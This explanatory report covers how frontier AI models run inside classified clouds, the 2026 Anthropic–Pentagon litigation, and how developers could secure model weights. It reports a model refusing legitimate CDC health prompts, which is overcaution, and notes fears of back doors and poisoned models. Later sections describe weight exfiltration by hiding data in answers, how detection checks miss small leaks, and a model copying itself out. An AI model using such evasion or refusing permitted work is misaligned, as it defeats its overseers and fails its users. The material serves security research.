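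An air gap would not have stopped any of the three, because they already had access inside it. A well-run cloud might have made Schulte's theft harder, because it can give every administrator a separate account, record what each one does and keep data off machines where someone could plug in a storage device. The CIA's cloud had detailed permissions and logging from the start. But logs help only if somebody reads them in time, and they would not have shown Teixeira photographing a page with his phone.

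Moving to a commercial cloud also adds the cloud company's cleared employees to an agency's insiders, and some of them maintain machines that many agencies share. If the cloud's internal controls fail, a single insider could reach more data than one working on an agency's separate network. Whether the move has reduced insider risk overall depends on how well those controls work, and the government has published no test of them.

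### Flaws on both sides of the gap

In November 2026 the NSA's classified internal network, NSA Net, became so unreliable that the agency staggered employees' arrivals to limit how many logged in at once. *NSA Net, agency's classified internal network, faces unspecified disruptions* (Matishak, 2026) reports that two people did not believe a cyberattack was responsible. Starks later included the NSA in a list of recent intrusions, but accounts from people familiar with the outage point to a technical fault.

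Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, linked the outage to patching of PHP, a programming language that much of the public web uses, according to DiMolfetta's *Outage of NSA’s classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say* (2026). The network seemed to be working normally again by 20 November. A source said in Matishak's *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* (2026) that the NSA's national security work had continued during the outage.

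The NSA evidently needed to patch PHP even on NSA Net, a closed network, and the patch caused trouble. Nobody has described NSA Net as a commercial cloud, but commercial clouds share far more code with the outside world than one programming language. Operators of an air-gapped region therefore have to weigh the risk of leaving a known flaw unpatched against the risk that a hurried patch will break something.

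The gap makes such a flaw harder to use. Hackers on the internet can exploit it immediately against a commercial region, but they first need a way into a classified one. An insider already has access, and a technician with an ordinary account might use the flaw to gain powers that the job does not include. Weak personnel security and weak shared code therefore make each other more dangerous.

Spies also have good reason to study the code before it moves into the classified clouds. In early 2024 Microsoft disclosed that hackers, whom the US government had previously identified as part of Russia's foreign intelligence service, had accessed some of its source code and internal systems. The Cyber Safety Review Board mentioned this intrusion but did not investigate it, and did not report that the hackers had changed any code. Just reading the code could help them find flaws that also exist in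 Microsoft's classified clouds.

The evidence therefore supports a narrow version of the claim that the copy stayed secure. An air-gapped region is much safer than an ordinary cloud against a remote hacker using a stolen password, a forged login or a flaw in a public-facing system. It protects much less against a cleared insider or a tampered product. Hostile intelligence services have the patience to try both, and the public record contains the least evidence on whether the separation has stopped them.

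## How do frontier AI models run inside classified clouds, and who controls them there?

A frontier model enters a classified cloud region like other commercial products, after being built outside it by people the government has mostly not vetted. Unlike a database program, the model is trained to follow limits set by its maker, so it may refuse some requests. In 2026 Anthropic and the Defense Department went to court over who decides what such a model may do for the military. The case made public much about how these deployments work.

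### How the models got in

In May 2024 Microsoft told Bloomberg that it had spent 18 months putting GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, into an air-gapped Top Secret cloud. William Chappell, a Microsoft technology chief, said the model was static, meaning it could read the files analysts gave it but did not learn from them. The agencies still had to test and accredit the service.

Anthropic relied on partners to make Claude, its family of models, available for classified work. In November 2024 it announced that government users could run Claude on a platform from Palantir, which makes data-analysis software for armed forces and intelligence agencies. The platform was accredited for Secret data and hosted by AWS. An April 2026 court order, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), dates the use of Claude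 in connection with military operations to 2024. In December 2024 the CIA's La'Naia Jones said that analysts were already using generative AI "actively", according to Nextgov/FCW.

Since March 2025, the Defense Department has used Claude Gov, Anthropic's set of models for national security customers, through its partners' platforms. The date comes from the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin's ruling in one of Anthropic's two lawsuits.

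An air-gapped region cannot connect to a model developer's own servers, so the weights of any model used there must be stored inside the region.

| Deployment | Classification level | Weights inside? | Further trained inside? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 in Microsoft's cloud, May 2024 | Top Secret | Yes | No |
| Claude on Palantir's platform, November 2024 | Secret | Yes, if the whole service is air-gapped | No sign of it |
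| Claude Gov at the Defense Department, from March 2025 | Varies by platform | Yes, on the department's or its contractors' systems | No |
| Claude Gov Sonnet 4.5 on Amazon Bedrock, November 2025 | Secret | Yes | No sign of it |

As far as is publicly known, agencies run these models but do not train them further. Training a model on intelligence reports might help it understand such reports better, but it can also leave traces of them in the weights. Officials would then probably have to classify the weights, and the developer could not take them back.

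The agencies want a wider choice of models. In February 2026, OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon. That August, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The NSA also plays a leading role in the government's voluntary programme for testing models. There appears to be no public list of which models each agency runs at which classification level.

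### One deployment, step by step

Claude Gov at the Defense Department is the best-documented case. Anthropic's head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, described the arrangement in a court declaration, and Lin found that the government did not dispute the main points. The deployment works roughly like this:

1. **The government vets the company.** The Defense Department's security agency took 18 months to grant Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance, which lets the company support classified projects.
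2. **Anthropic trains the model on its commercial side.** It keeps its own copy of the weights there.
3. **Anthropic hands over the model.** It gives the weights to the department or to one of its main contractors. The files presumably enter the classified network through a cross-domain solution or on a physical drive.
4. **The customer tests it.** The cloud company and the department run security tests and their own evaluations. Testers give the model prompts that resemble real work, then compare its answers with those of other models and of people. Anthropic answers questions and responds to feedback, but it doesn't run or supervise the tests.
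5. **The cloud company hosts it.** Once officials approve the model for operational use, the host loads the weights onto AI chips inside the network.
6. **Staff use it.** A prompt travels from an analyst's computer to those chips and the answer comes back, all within the government's network. Anthropic cannot see the prompts.

The tests in step 4 matter more for a model than for ordinary software. A virus scanner can search a program for known malicious code, but it cannot predict how a model will behave from the billions of numbers that make it up. Testers have to judge the model by its answers, and they can try only a small fraction of the questions staff might ask, so they could miss a fault that appears only in rare circumstances.

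After approval, the model stays as it is. Anthropic can't access it, alter it or switch it off. The company also can't fix it with a small update, as a software company would fix a program. It has to train a complete replacement, which the customer tests from the beginning.

### What the developer can no longer see or fix

Anthropic guards against misuse of its commercial service by training Claude to decline some requests, running software that looks for harmful use and can sometimes intervene, and requiring customers to accept a usage policy. Claude Gov has only a limited version of the monitoring software, which gives prompts a risk score but can't block anything, and Anthropic can't see the scores. If an official used the model to spy on a former spouse, Anthropic couldn't detect it or stop it by closing an account.

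Anthropic therefore has only the Defense Department's promise to follow its usage policy. Lin called the policy "a purely contractual limit" because the company has no technical means to enforce it and cannot directly see how the department uses the model.

Problems with a model also take longer to fix in a classified region. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) found that Claude was refusing some of its prompts, possibly because questions about dangerous diseases can look like attempts to make a weapon. The CDC was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. In a classified region, the prompts that caused the refusals might be secret, as a cloud service's error logs can be, and staff might then have to wait for a new model.

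The developer also loses usage data. Commercial developers use this data to learn where a model fails, what people want from it and how they try to get around its limits. Intelligence work probably includes unusual and demanding tasks, but Anthropic learns about them only from what officials choose to tell it.

A developer in this position can only find out how its customer uses a model by asking. In January 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. According to press reports that Anthropic submitted to the court, the company raised concerns with Palantir about its technology's role in the operation. The Defense Department said an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude, and later gave this as one of its reasons for distrusting the company. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department before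 it acted that the company had no objection to that use.

### What the agency gives up

The main disadvantage for the agency is that it gets new models later than commercial customers, who can switch to a model on the day the developer releases it. Models can reach a classified region much faster than most cloud services do, but each new one must be transferred and tested, and an agency whose testers are busy will wait longer.

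The Defense Department's copy of Claude lags behind the commercial version, but it can't change after the tests, so officials know they are using the model they approved. A commercial developer can change its service at any time, and a task that worked for customers last week may no longer work.

The agency also takes over monitoring for misuse. Anthropic can't warn it when an agency employee is misusing the model, so someone inside the agency has to read the risk scores and act on them. The earlier leaks by cleared insiders suggest that agencies do not always do this well.

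### The quarrel over two limits

Anthropic's terms for the Defense Department were looser than its commercial ones. By January 2026 they allowed offensive cyber operations, some intelligence collection and analysis of foreign intelligence. They still banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system finds a target, decides to attack it and fires without a person's approval.

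In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing a new deployment on GenAI.mil, a Defense Department AI platform. The department asked Anthropic to drop its limits and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. In January 2026 the secretary of defense, Pete Hegseth, ordered the department to put "any lawful use" wording into all its contracts for AI services.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to agree. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, the department would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of military work. Or he might make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private companies' production for national defence. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because the first treated the company as a danger and the second treated it as indispensable.

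Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, but gave departments that depended on it up to six months to do so. Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all business with the company. He signed the formal decision on 3 March. NNSA, the nuclear weapons agency, was among the agencies that acted, telling its teams to pause any NNSA-funded work that used Anthropic's models.

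Anthropic's objections were partly practical. Amodei said Claude was not yet reliable enough to choose targets on its own, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He also said AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so "lawful" was too weak a limit. He accepted that the military makes military decisions, and offered to help the department move to another supplier.

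The department mainly argued that a military gives a company a veto over any operation that needs the company's permission. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said its leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception. Such a call could come at a very bad moment. According to MeriTalk, Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, later wrote that military authority and control belong to the president and the department, "not a tech company".

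Michael also made a technical argument in a memo of 2 March, warning that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model might contain hidden biases or back doors. Both lawsuits came to centre on this argument.

### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth had used two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge each in a different court. Lin ruled for the company in California on 27 August. On 25 September a panel of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled 2–1 against Anthropic in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

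| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, for national security systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage or otherwise "subvert" a system | Sabotage or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
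| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation stands |

Lin found no evidence that Anthropic could interfere with a deployed model. Michael had warned in a declaration on 17 March that the company might well shut Claude off during an operation. His second declaration, a week later, dropped that claim and discussed only the risk from new versions. The government's lawyers then told the court that the department worried Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future model, and that real-time access was not its "true concern".

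In Lin's view, the remaining risk was not unique to Anthropic, because many suppliers could hide something harmful in an update. The record also contained no explanation of why the department's own tests would miss it. She read section 3252 as a law against covert attacks and saw no reason to apply it to a company that had stated its terms openly.

Lin also thought the government's conduct was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. In April the White House was discussing Anthropic's new Mythos model with the company, and the NSA had reportedly begun to deploy it. Lin concluded that Hegseth and Trump had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing it for criticising the government in public.

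For the appeals judges, by contrast, Anthropic's statement that it had no "kill switch" did not settle the matter, because the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion at length, including the judges' point that the department cannot use AI systems "that remain trapped in amber". The department will need new models, and Anthropic will decide what those models refuse to do.

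The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that the definition in the 2018 law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why". It also pointed out that Claude's restrictions had stopped it from doing tasks for government users more than once. The CDC's trouble is probably one of these cases, but Lin gave it little weight because the CDC had been using the commercial model.

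Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought that "manipulate", listed alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", referred to deliberate and deceptive acts. She also warned that Anthropic's replacement would likewise have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being legally deemed a national security threat. CCIA, a technology trade association that had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, makes a similar complaint on behalf of contractors in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

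### Who has the better of the argument?

The two courts disagree less about the technology than their rulings suggest. Neither relied on a finding that Anthropic can change a model running in a classified network. The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower wording of section 3252. The main technical question is whether a supplier's influence over the next version of a model is dangerous enough to justify excluding the supplier.

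The majority is right that the influence is real. A customer that wants to stay current with AI has to keep accepting new models from outside, and tests reveal only part of what those models will do. Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

But Lin is also right that this applies to every supplier of such models. OpenAI and Google also train theirs to refuse some requests, so the argument can't by itself explain why Anthropic is riskier. The government's explanation was that it didn't trust a company so publicly opposed to some military uses to deliver a model that worked when needed. Lin thought nothing in the record supported inferring secret sabotage from open disagreement. The majority thought the department did not have to show that Anthropic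 was likely to deceive it, since the open restrictions were enough.

The rulings directly conflict over motive. Hegseth's announcement, which accused Anthropic of "arrogance", and Michael's memo, which complained about the company's dealings with the press, support Lin's reading. The government replied that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without losing its contracts and ran into trouble only when it rejected the new term, and this supports the majority. But the government also told Lin's court that it would have worried about altered models whatever the contract said, so signing might not have removed the supposed risk.

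### Where the case stands

On 13 October Anthropic asked the appeals court to reconsider, either with the same panel or with all its judges. The company argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Anthropic also says Hegseth did not give the notice the law required before he acted. The panel had called any such mistake harmless because Anthropic later got a chance to respond and did not change Hegseth's mind.

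Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reports that Leon Panetta, a former CIA director and defense secretary, is among the request's supporters. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch.

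The designation under the 2018 law remains in force for now and keeps Claude out of the Defense Department's systems and contractors' work for the department. The department's 180-day period for removing Anthropic's products ended in early September. The designation does not cover agencies outside the department, such as the CIA, and Lin's ruling removed most of the wider ban.

### Why parts of the NSA lost Mythos 5

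Anthropic announced its first Mythos model on 7 April 2026 for defensive cybersecurity, which is part of the NSA's job. The NSA reportedly began deploying the model that month, even though the agency is part of the Defense Department, whose secretary, Pete Hegseth, had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk only weeks before.

In early June the Defense Department reviewed Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk and kept it (Miller, 2026, *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*). About three weeks later, parts of the NSA lost access to a newer model, Mythos 5, after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). The loss of access therefore resulted from a political decision, and there is no indication that a spy, a technical fault or Anthropic was responsible.

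The government can argue for such limits on the grounds that a president is responsible for the whole executive branch and may not want one agency to depend on a supplier that another part of the government has labelled a risk. But any staff who had built their work around Mythos 5 had to find a substitute, and a weaker model might miss flaws that Mythos 5 would find. Two months later, the NSA wanted access to "all" models, which suggests that it saw a disadvantage in having fewer.

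### Who can change a model or take it away?

An air gap keeps outside hackers away from a model's weights and prevents the developer from reading an agency's prompts or changing a deployed copy. It does not block forbidden uses by people who have access to the model. Contracts and law have to specify how an agency may use the model and who may change or withdraw it.

If an agency used Claude Gov for mass surveillance, Anthropic would probably have to learn of it from a whistleblower or a journalist. It could then say that the agency had broken the contract, refuse to supply new versions and sue, but the existing copy would keep working because Anthropic has no means to switch it off. A court might order the agency to stop using it, but judges are reluctant to interfere with national security. In April, the appeals court refused to suspend the designation after weighing financial harm to one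 company against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

The government can keep running an old model, ban a supplier or threaten to compel one, as Hegseth did. But it can't easily make the next model itself, because that takes the developer's researchers, methods and computing power. Amazon had a similar hold over the CIA, but AI developers have a stronger one because a frontier model from 2024 is already badly out of date, while a storage service from 2020 is still useful.

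The CIA and Amazon had less to disagree about in 2013. Amazon was selling storage and computing power, and the published dispute over its contract did not concern which intelligence operations its machines could support. A frontier developer may care a great deal about which operations its models support. Before it puts them in a state-controlled facility, the two sides need to agree on permitted uses, who checks those uses, and what happens to the weights if the two sides have a serious dispute. Anthropic's contract with the Defense Department covered permitted uses and held for about two years, until the department wanted different terms.

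## What changes when the secret belongs to the AI developer?

Amazon has no use for the secrets it stores for the CIA. Its engineers do not need to read them, and its other customers never ask for them. An AI developer's weights, however, are its main product. Its researchers work on them every day, and it earns money by letting the public use them. These differences bear on the fourth premise of the argument from precedent, that frontier AI is similar enough to the CIA's cloud for the same method to protect it.

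| | The CIA's commercial cloud | A frontier developer's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the secret | The government | The company |
| Users | Cleared staff of the intelligence agencies | The company's researchers and engineers, and anyone who pays for the service |
| Connections | The agencies' closed network | The company's offices and the public internet |
| Copies | In regions that officials have approved | In every data centre that serves the model |
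| Who suffers from a theft | Mostly the government and its sources | The company, and anyone the thief then harms |
| How long the secret matters | Often decades | Perhaps a year or two |

The CIA buys security to protect its own secrets, and the government would suffer most of the damage from a leak. An AI developer would suffer only part of the damage if its model weights were stolen. Suppose, with invented figures, that a theft would cost the developer $5 billion and everyone else $20 billion, and that a $1 billion security programme would cut the chance of theft by 10 percentage points. On average, the programme would save society $2.5 billion but the developer only $500 million, so a developer that considered only its own interests would not pay for it.

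Competition makes this worse. When AWS's Secret region lacked a service for years, the agencies had few alternatives. An AI developer's customers can switch to a rival the same day, so the developer may lose customers if security slows it down.

### What a vault does when other copies remain

Putting a copy of a model in a classified region protects only that copy. An attacker could still steal the weights from a less secure copy, which is one of the 38 ways to steal weights that RAND lists.

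In an example with invented numbers, a developer keeps a model at 20 commercial sites, each with an independent 1% chance per year of losing it to a thief. The chance that all 20 keep it safe for a year is 0.99^20, or about 81.8%, which leaves an 18.2% chance of at least one theft. If the government adds a copy in a vault with a yearly risk of 0.1%, the chance of a theft rises slightly, because the vault is one more place to steal from and the commercial copies are no safer than before.

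| Where the copies are | Chance of at least one theft in a year |
|---|---|
| 20 commercial sites | 18.2% |
| 20 commercial sites and the vault | 18.3% |
| 19 commercial sites and the vault | 17.5% |
| 20 sites, all as safe as the vault | 2.0% |
| The vault alone | 0.1% |

Real sites run much the same software and often share administrators, so they are not independent. If one flaw opened all of them at once, the chance of at least one theft could be as low as 1%, but adding a vault still could not reduce it.

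The existing government deployments resemble the second row of the table. The air gap protects the government's prompts and documents, but a spy who wants Claude Gov can try to steal the copy that Anthropic keeps on its commercial side.

A vault still helps a great deal while it holds the only copy. Customers don't need a model until the developer has finished training and testing it, so the vault can hold the only copy until then. With the same invented risks, the chance of theft over six months would be 0.5% at one ordinary site and about 0.05% in the vault. A theft at that stage would also be unusually damaging, because the thief would have the model before anyone outside the company had prepared for what it could do.

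This early period may become more important. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, set out draft rules for the highest of RAND's five security levels. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security staff from AI companies, government specialists and data centre firms. The draft's main use case is a company close to automating AI research. It argues that at that point a model's value increasingly comes from doing research inside the company, more than from serving customers. A developer could then keep its best model in a vault for months and still profit from it.

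But the secure facility has to actually hold the only copy of the weights. A copy forgotten on one laptop would undo most of the benefit. A 2025 talk on AI data centres, *Security*, mentioned that weights were sometimes still on researchers' own machines and laptops.

### How long would a theft take?

The size of the weights helps the defender because larger files take longer to steal. If a model has one trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) and each takes up two bytes, the file is 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Sending it over a connection of 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second would take 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours, so a thief could finish in an evening.

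A developer can make this much slower by limiting how fast data may leave the machines that hold the weights.

| Limit on outgoing data | Time to send 2 terabytes |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days |
| 100 kilobits per second | 5.1 years |

A delay of weeks gives the security team time to notice the theft, and a delay of years may make it pointless because the model will be obsolete when the last piece arrives. The limit has to cover the whole site, because 10,000 servers each sending 1 megabit per second could together send the file in under half an hour. Thieves can also compress the file first, as *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) warns. Compressing it to a quarter of its size would cut every transfer time in the table by three quarters.

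Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had put "preliminary" limits of this kind in place, among more than 100 security controls. It said the limits had also forced it to learn what data was leaving its systems and why. The controls were mainly meant to defend against skilled non-state attackers.

A public AI service cannot set the limit very low, because it has to send answers to its customers. The lowest workable limit depends on how much the model writes. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a blog post from an AI safety organisation, argues that a developer's best model may write surprisingly little compared with its size. Models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. By a common rule of thumb, a developer trains a model on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the trillion-parameter model would train on about 20 trillion. By the post's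 estimate, the model would handle at most ten or a hundred times that many tokens in use, because a company with more demand would do better to train a stronger model.

If the model writes 200 trillion tokens over its lifetime, at two bytes each, its output comes to 400 terabytes, or 200 times the size of the weights. That would give a thief plenty of room to hide a copy of the weights. The post therefore suggests keeping the strong model in an inner data centre and a weaker model, whose theft the developer could tolerate, in both the inner data centre and an outer one. The weaker model can predict most of what the strong one will write, so the inner data centre only has to send corrections. In the post's optimistic case, these take a tenth of a bit per token, which would shrink the lifetime output to 2.5 terabytes. That is not much more than the size of the weights, so a thief would have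 to take over almost all of the output to smuggle out a copy.

The author guessed that there was about a 25% chance that such a scheme could cheaply force thieves to break into the building, and about a 60% chance that it would be a useful extra defence. The author was not a security expert and did not have the companies' usage figures. Some of RAND's experts thought output limits were extremely useful and compatible with normal business, while others thought they were ineffective and very harmful to it.

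A thief who controls the server could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers, for example by choosing "big" for a 0 and "large" for a 1. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) developed a check for this in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*. A model chooses its words partly at random, but the randomness comes from a starting number called a seed. A trusted server running the same model with the same prompt and seed should therefore choose almost exactly the same words. If the first server has altered words to carry a message, its answers will differ from the trusted server's by more than small calculation errors can explain.

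The researchers tested the check on four open models. On the largest, with 30 billion parameters, it cut the data a thief could smuggle out unnoticed to less than 0.5% of the traffic. They estimate that stealing a 1-terabyte model from a service that sends out a terabyte a day would take more than 200 days instead of one. The result is encouraging, but frontier models are far larger than those tested. The trusted server also needs a copy of the weights, so the developer has to isolate it especially well.

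The check works less well for small secrets. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) found that some attacks that leak a few hundredths of a bit per token went unnoticed for 250 answers. At 500 tokens per answer and 0.03 bits per token, those answers would carry about 470 characters. That is too little to steal 2 terabytes but enough for an encryption key or the gist of a new training method.

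Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that some of a developer's methods can leak without a network, through a brief conversation or a glance at a screen. A rival state with enough chips could use those methods to train a similar model.

### What would level 5 require?

RAND's five levels describe which attackers a system should be able to stop. Each level includes everything in the levels below it. RAND based the levels on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies.

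| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, access logs |
| 2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software through which staff can use weights without copying them, two independent layers of security |
| 4 | Standard operations by the leading state hackers | Output limits built into hardware, four layers |
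| 5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight layers |

The most capable countries can each run more than 100 operations a year of the kind that level 4 should stop, but only a handful of the kind that level 5 should stop. OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below level 3, so a hostile state would not need an exceptional effort to steal from either company.

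Level 5 requires protection equivalent to what the intelligence agencies require for Top Secret compartmented information. This is only one of many requirements, so a Top Secret cloud region would not automatically reach level 5. The level also requires software and hardware that the organisation makes itself or gets from an extremely reliable source. AWS's classified regions would probably fall short because they use shared code and outside suppliers.

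RAND also exempts "production use", meaning the copies that serve customers, from the isolated network. It hoped that new hardware would one day protect those copies too. In 2024 it concluded that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible". Some of its experts did not accept the top end of the scale, either because they thought the level 3 measures would stop any attacker or because they thought no system could seriously hinder a top state's best operation.

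Several groups have since tried to turn the levels into working rules. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues goes furthest. It adds requirements to NIST's catalogue of security controls, which assessors of classified clouds use. Thiergart and colleagues plan to base the full version on the Defense Department's rules for Secret clouds. The current draft covers the measures that take longest to prepare, such as those involving buildings and chips. The aim is for developers to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so.

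The draft puts the whole research operation on an air-gapped network inside buildings that follow the rules for SCIFs. The weights stay in "weight enclaves", smaller isolated networks that each occupy a single site and run only approved software. Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave, so that even an attack nobody notices would take too long to succeed. The draft also counts the AI model as a possible insider, a risk the CIA does not face with a database, because a model with bad goals might try to copy itself out. It leaves most of that problem to later versions of the draft.

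Other work is at an earlier stage. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose five similar levels for know-how. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, from the American think tank IFP, calls for a national programme to reach the top level. The agenda for NIST's (2026) July workshop lists talks on a RAND standard for level 3 and a government framework for AI data centres.

The companies have been reluctant to promise much on their own. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says that AI able to automate top research teams would probably call for security near level 4, but it recommends this for the whole industry and says Anthropic cannot commit to following it alone. The company's earlier policy promised a pause if Anthropic could not put the required protections in place in time, according to GovAI's analysis, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic now argues that if a careful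 company stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. The argument suits Anthropic, but competitive pressure is a real difference from 2013, when the CIA could impose a slower, safer system on its own staff without losing them to a competitor.

### Who would be allowed in?

Frontier developers would find it very hard to follow the Defense Department's rule that only vetted US citizens at a supplier may access its Secret cloud. They recruit worldwide, so the rule would bar some of the people who designed a model from using the machines that run it. For example, a Canadian researcher in San Francisco could write the training program but could not log in to find out why it had crashed.

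A developer also cannot get its staff cleared just by asking. It would first need classified government work, and weights that it trains with its own money for its own customers do not clearly count as information that officials are allowed to classify.

Thiergart and colleagues therefore propose a private substitute. A developer would give every job one of five sensitivity levels and vet people more thoroughly at the higher ones. Staff would fill in a form modelled on the government's clearance questionnaire, and the company would interview them and their referees for the top two levels. It would screen them again every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Only people at the top level could enter the secure rooms without an escort, and two of them would have to be present at all times.

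The draft acknowledges that private vetting is "inherently limited". A company can check applicants only against records it can legally access, whereas the government can also use its own intelligence files. Even government vetting does not always prevent leaks, since Snowden, Schulte and Teixeira all held clearances.

The draft also has the developer's own chief security officer or site manager, instead of a government official, approve a site as secure. That person may be under pressure from managers who want to start a training run. Anthropic's policy addresses a related danger by recommending that developers of the most capable AI have controls strong enough to stop misuse by anyone inside the company, including its chief executive.

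RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a number in the low tens, while others said cutting access that far was unnecessary or unworkable. Better software could settle part of this dispute. Researchers can query a model, or measure what happens inside it, through a program that returns the results without giving them the weights. Hundreds of people could then work on a model while only a few had the access needed to copy it.

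### What would it cost to work offline?

A researcher at an AI company may change a few lines of code, run them on a model, look at the result and try again within minutes. The draft standard would forbid this kind of interactive work inside a weight enclave. Each change would have to pass tests and receive a digital signature before it could run there. Researchers could experiment more freely on the wider air-gapped network, but the best models would not be on it, so to use those models they would have to send requests to the enclave.

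The draft would also stop developers from linking enclaves in different buildings by network. Anything too large for the output limit would have to travel on encrypted drives. This could rule out training one model across several sites, a problem for the largest training runs because they need so many chips.

A classified region mainly takes in software and files from known suppliers, but an AI developer also trains on vast amounts of text from the public internet. A hostile state can publish anything there, including text that could give a model a hidden fault. Under the draft, all outside data would wait in a separate area for automatic screening, and people would review at least a sample of what the screening flagged. The draft acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to detect such attacks reliably.

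Anthropic has published the best first-hand evidence on how isolation affects an AI developer's work. In a roadmap that gives its goals as of May 2026, it said its first discussions had left it "skeptical" that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October, it had built prototype air-gapped environments and was running real workloads in them to measure the loss of productivity. It had not tested matching physical security, and it did not say how much productivity was lost. It said it planned to put some inference systems in isolated environments soon, which suggests that running a finished model in isolation is the easier part.

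The Anthropic employee who led the rewriting of the company's policy is more pessimistic about the rest. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written in a personal capacity, the employee argues that protecting weights from the best-resourced states seems "incompatible" in the near term with being a fast-moving AI company. The employee thinks a developer could do it within about two years only by pausing, perhaps for years, or by giving up most of its customers. This judgement is not neutral, because Anthropic would face the same choice and the employee thinks it would be a mistake for Anthropic to pause alone. But the long waits for new services in AWS's Secret region support it, and even a delay of weeks would matter to AI researchers.

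### How far does the comparison hold?

In one respect, model weights are easier to secure than intelligence, because nobody needs to read them. An analyst has to read a secret report to use it, and can then remember it or photograph it, as Teixeira did. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think-tank report that drew on 21 experts, calls weights "uniquely defensible" because a person can neither memorise them nor pass them on in conversation. At 3,000 characters a page, 2 terabytes of weights would fill almost 670 million pages. To steal them, an insider would need a network connection or a storage drive, and a secure building can control both.

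A model is also easier to defend because it mostly has to stay secret only until better ones are widely available, whereas the agencies may have to protect a source's name for 50 years. The agencies have experience that AI companies lack. The Foundation for American Innovation, another think tank, found that data centre standards seldom recommend enough protection against electronic eavesdropping outside classified settings, while SCIF rules have covered it for years.

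These are good reasons to think that the method could protect a finished model used by a small group inside one company. They are much weaker reasons to think it could protect a model sold to customers. The CIA's cloud is hard to attack largely because so few people can reach it, while a developer makes money by letting as many people as possible reach its models. The developer can keep customers away from the weights, but it still needs many copies of the model, and each copy has to send answers to the internet.

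The comparison is weakest for research. The programmers who wrote Amazon's software stayed on the commercial side, and the agencies brought in their secrets after the cloud was ready, so almost nobody had to both know the secrets and work in the open. At an AI company, the same people build the product and know the secret, so a secure facility for training would have to include the researchers as well as the weights.

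## Could a classified cloud be large enough to train frontier models?

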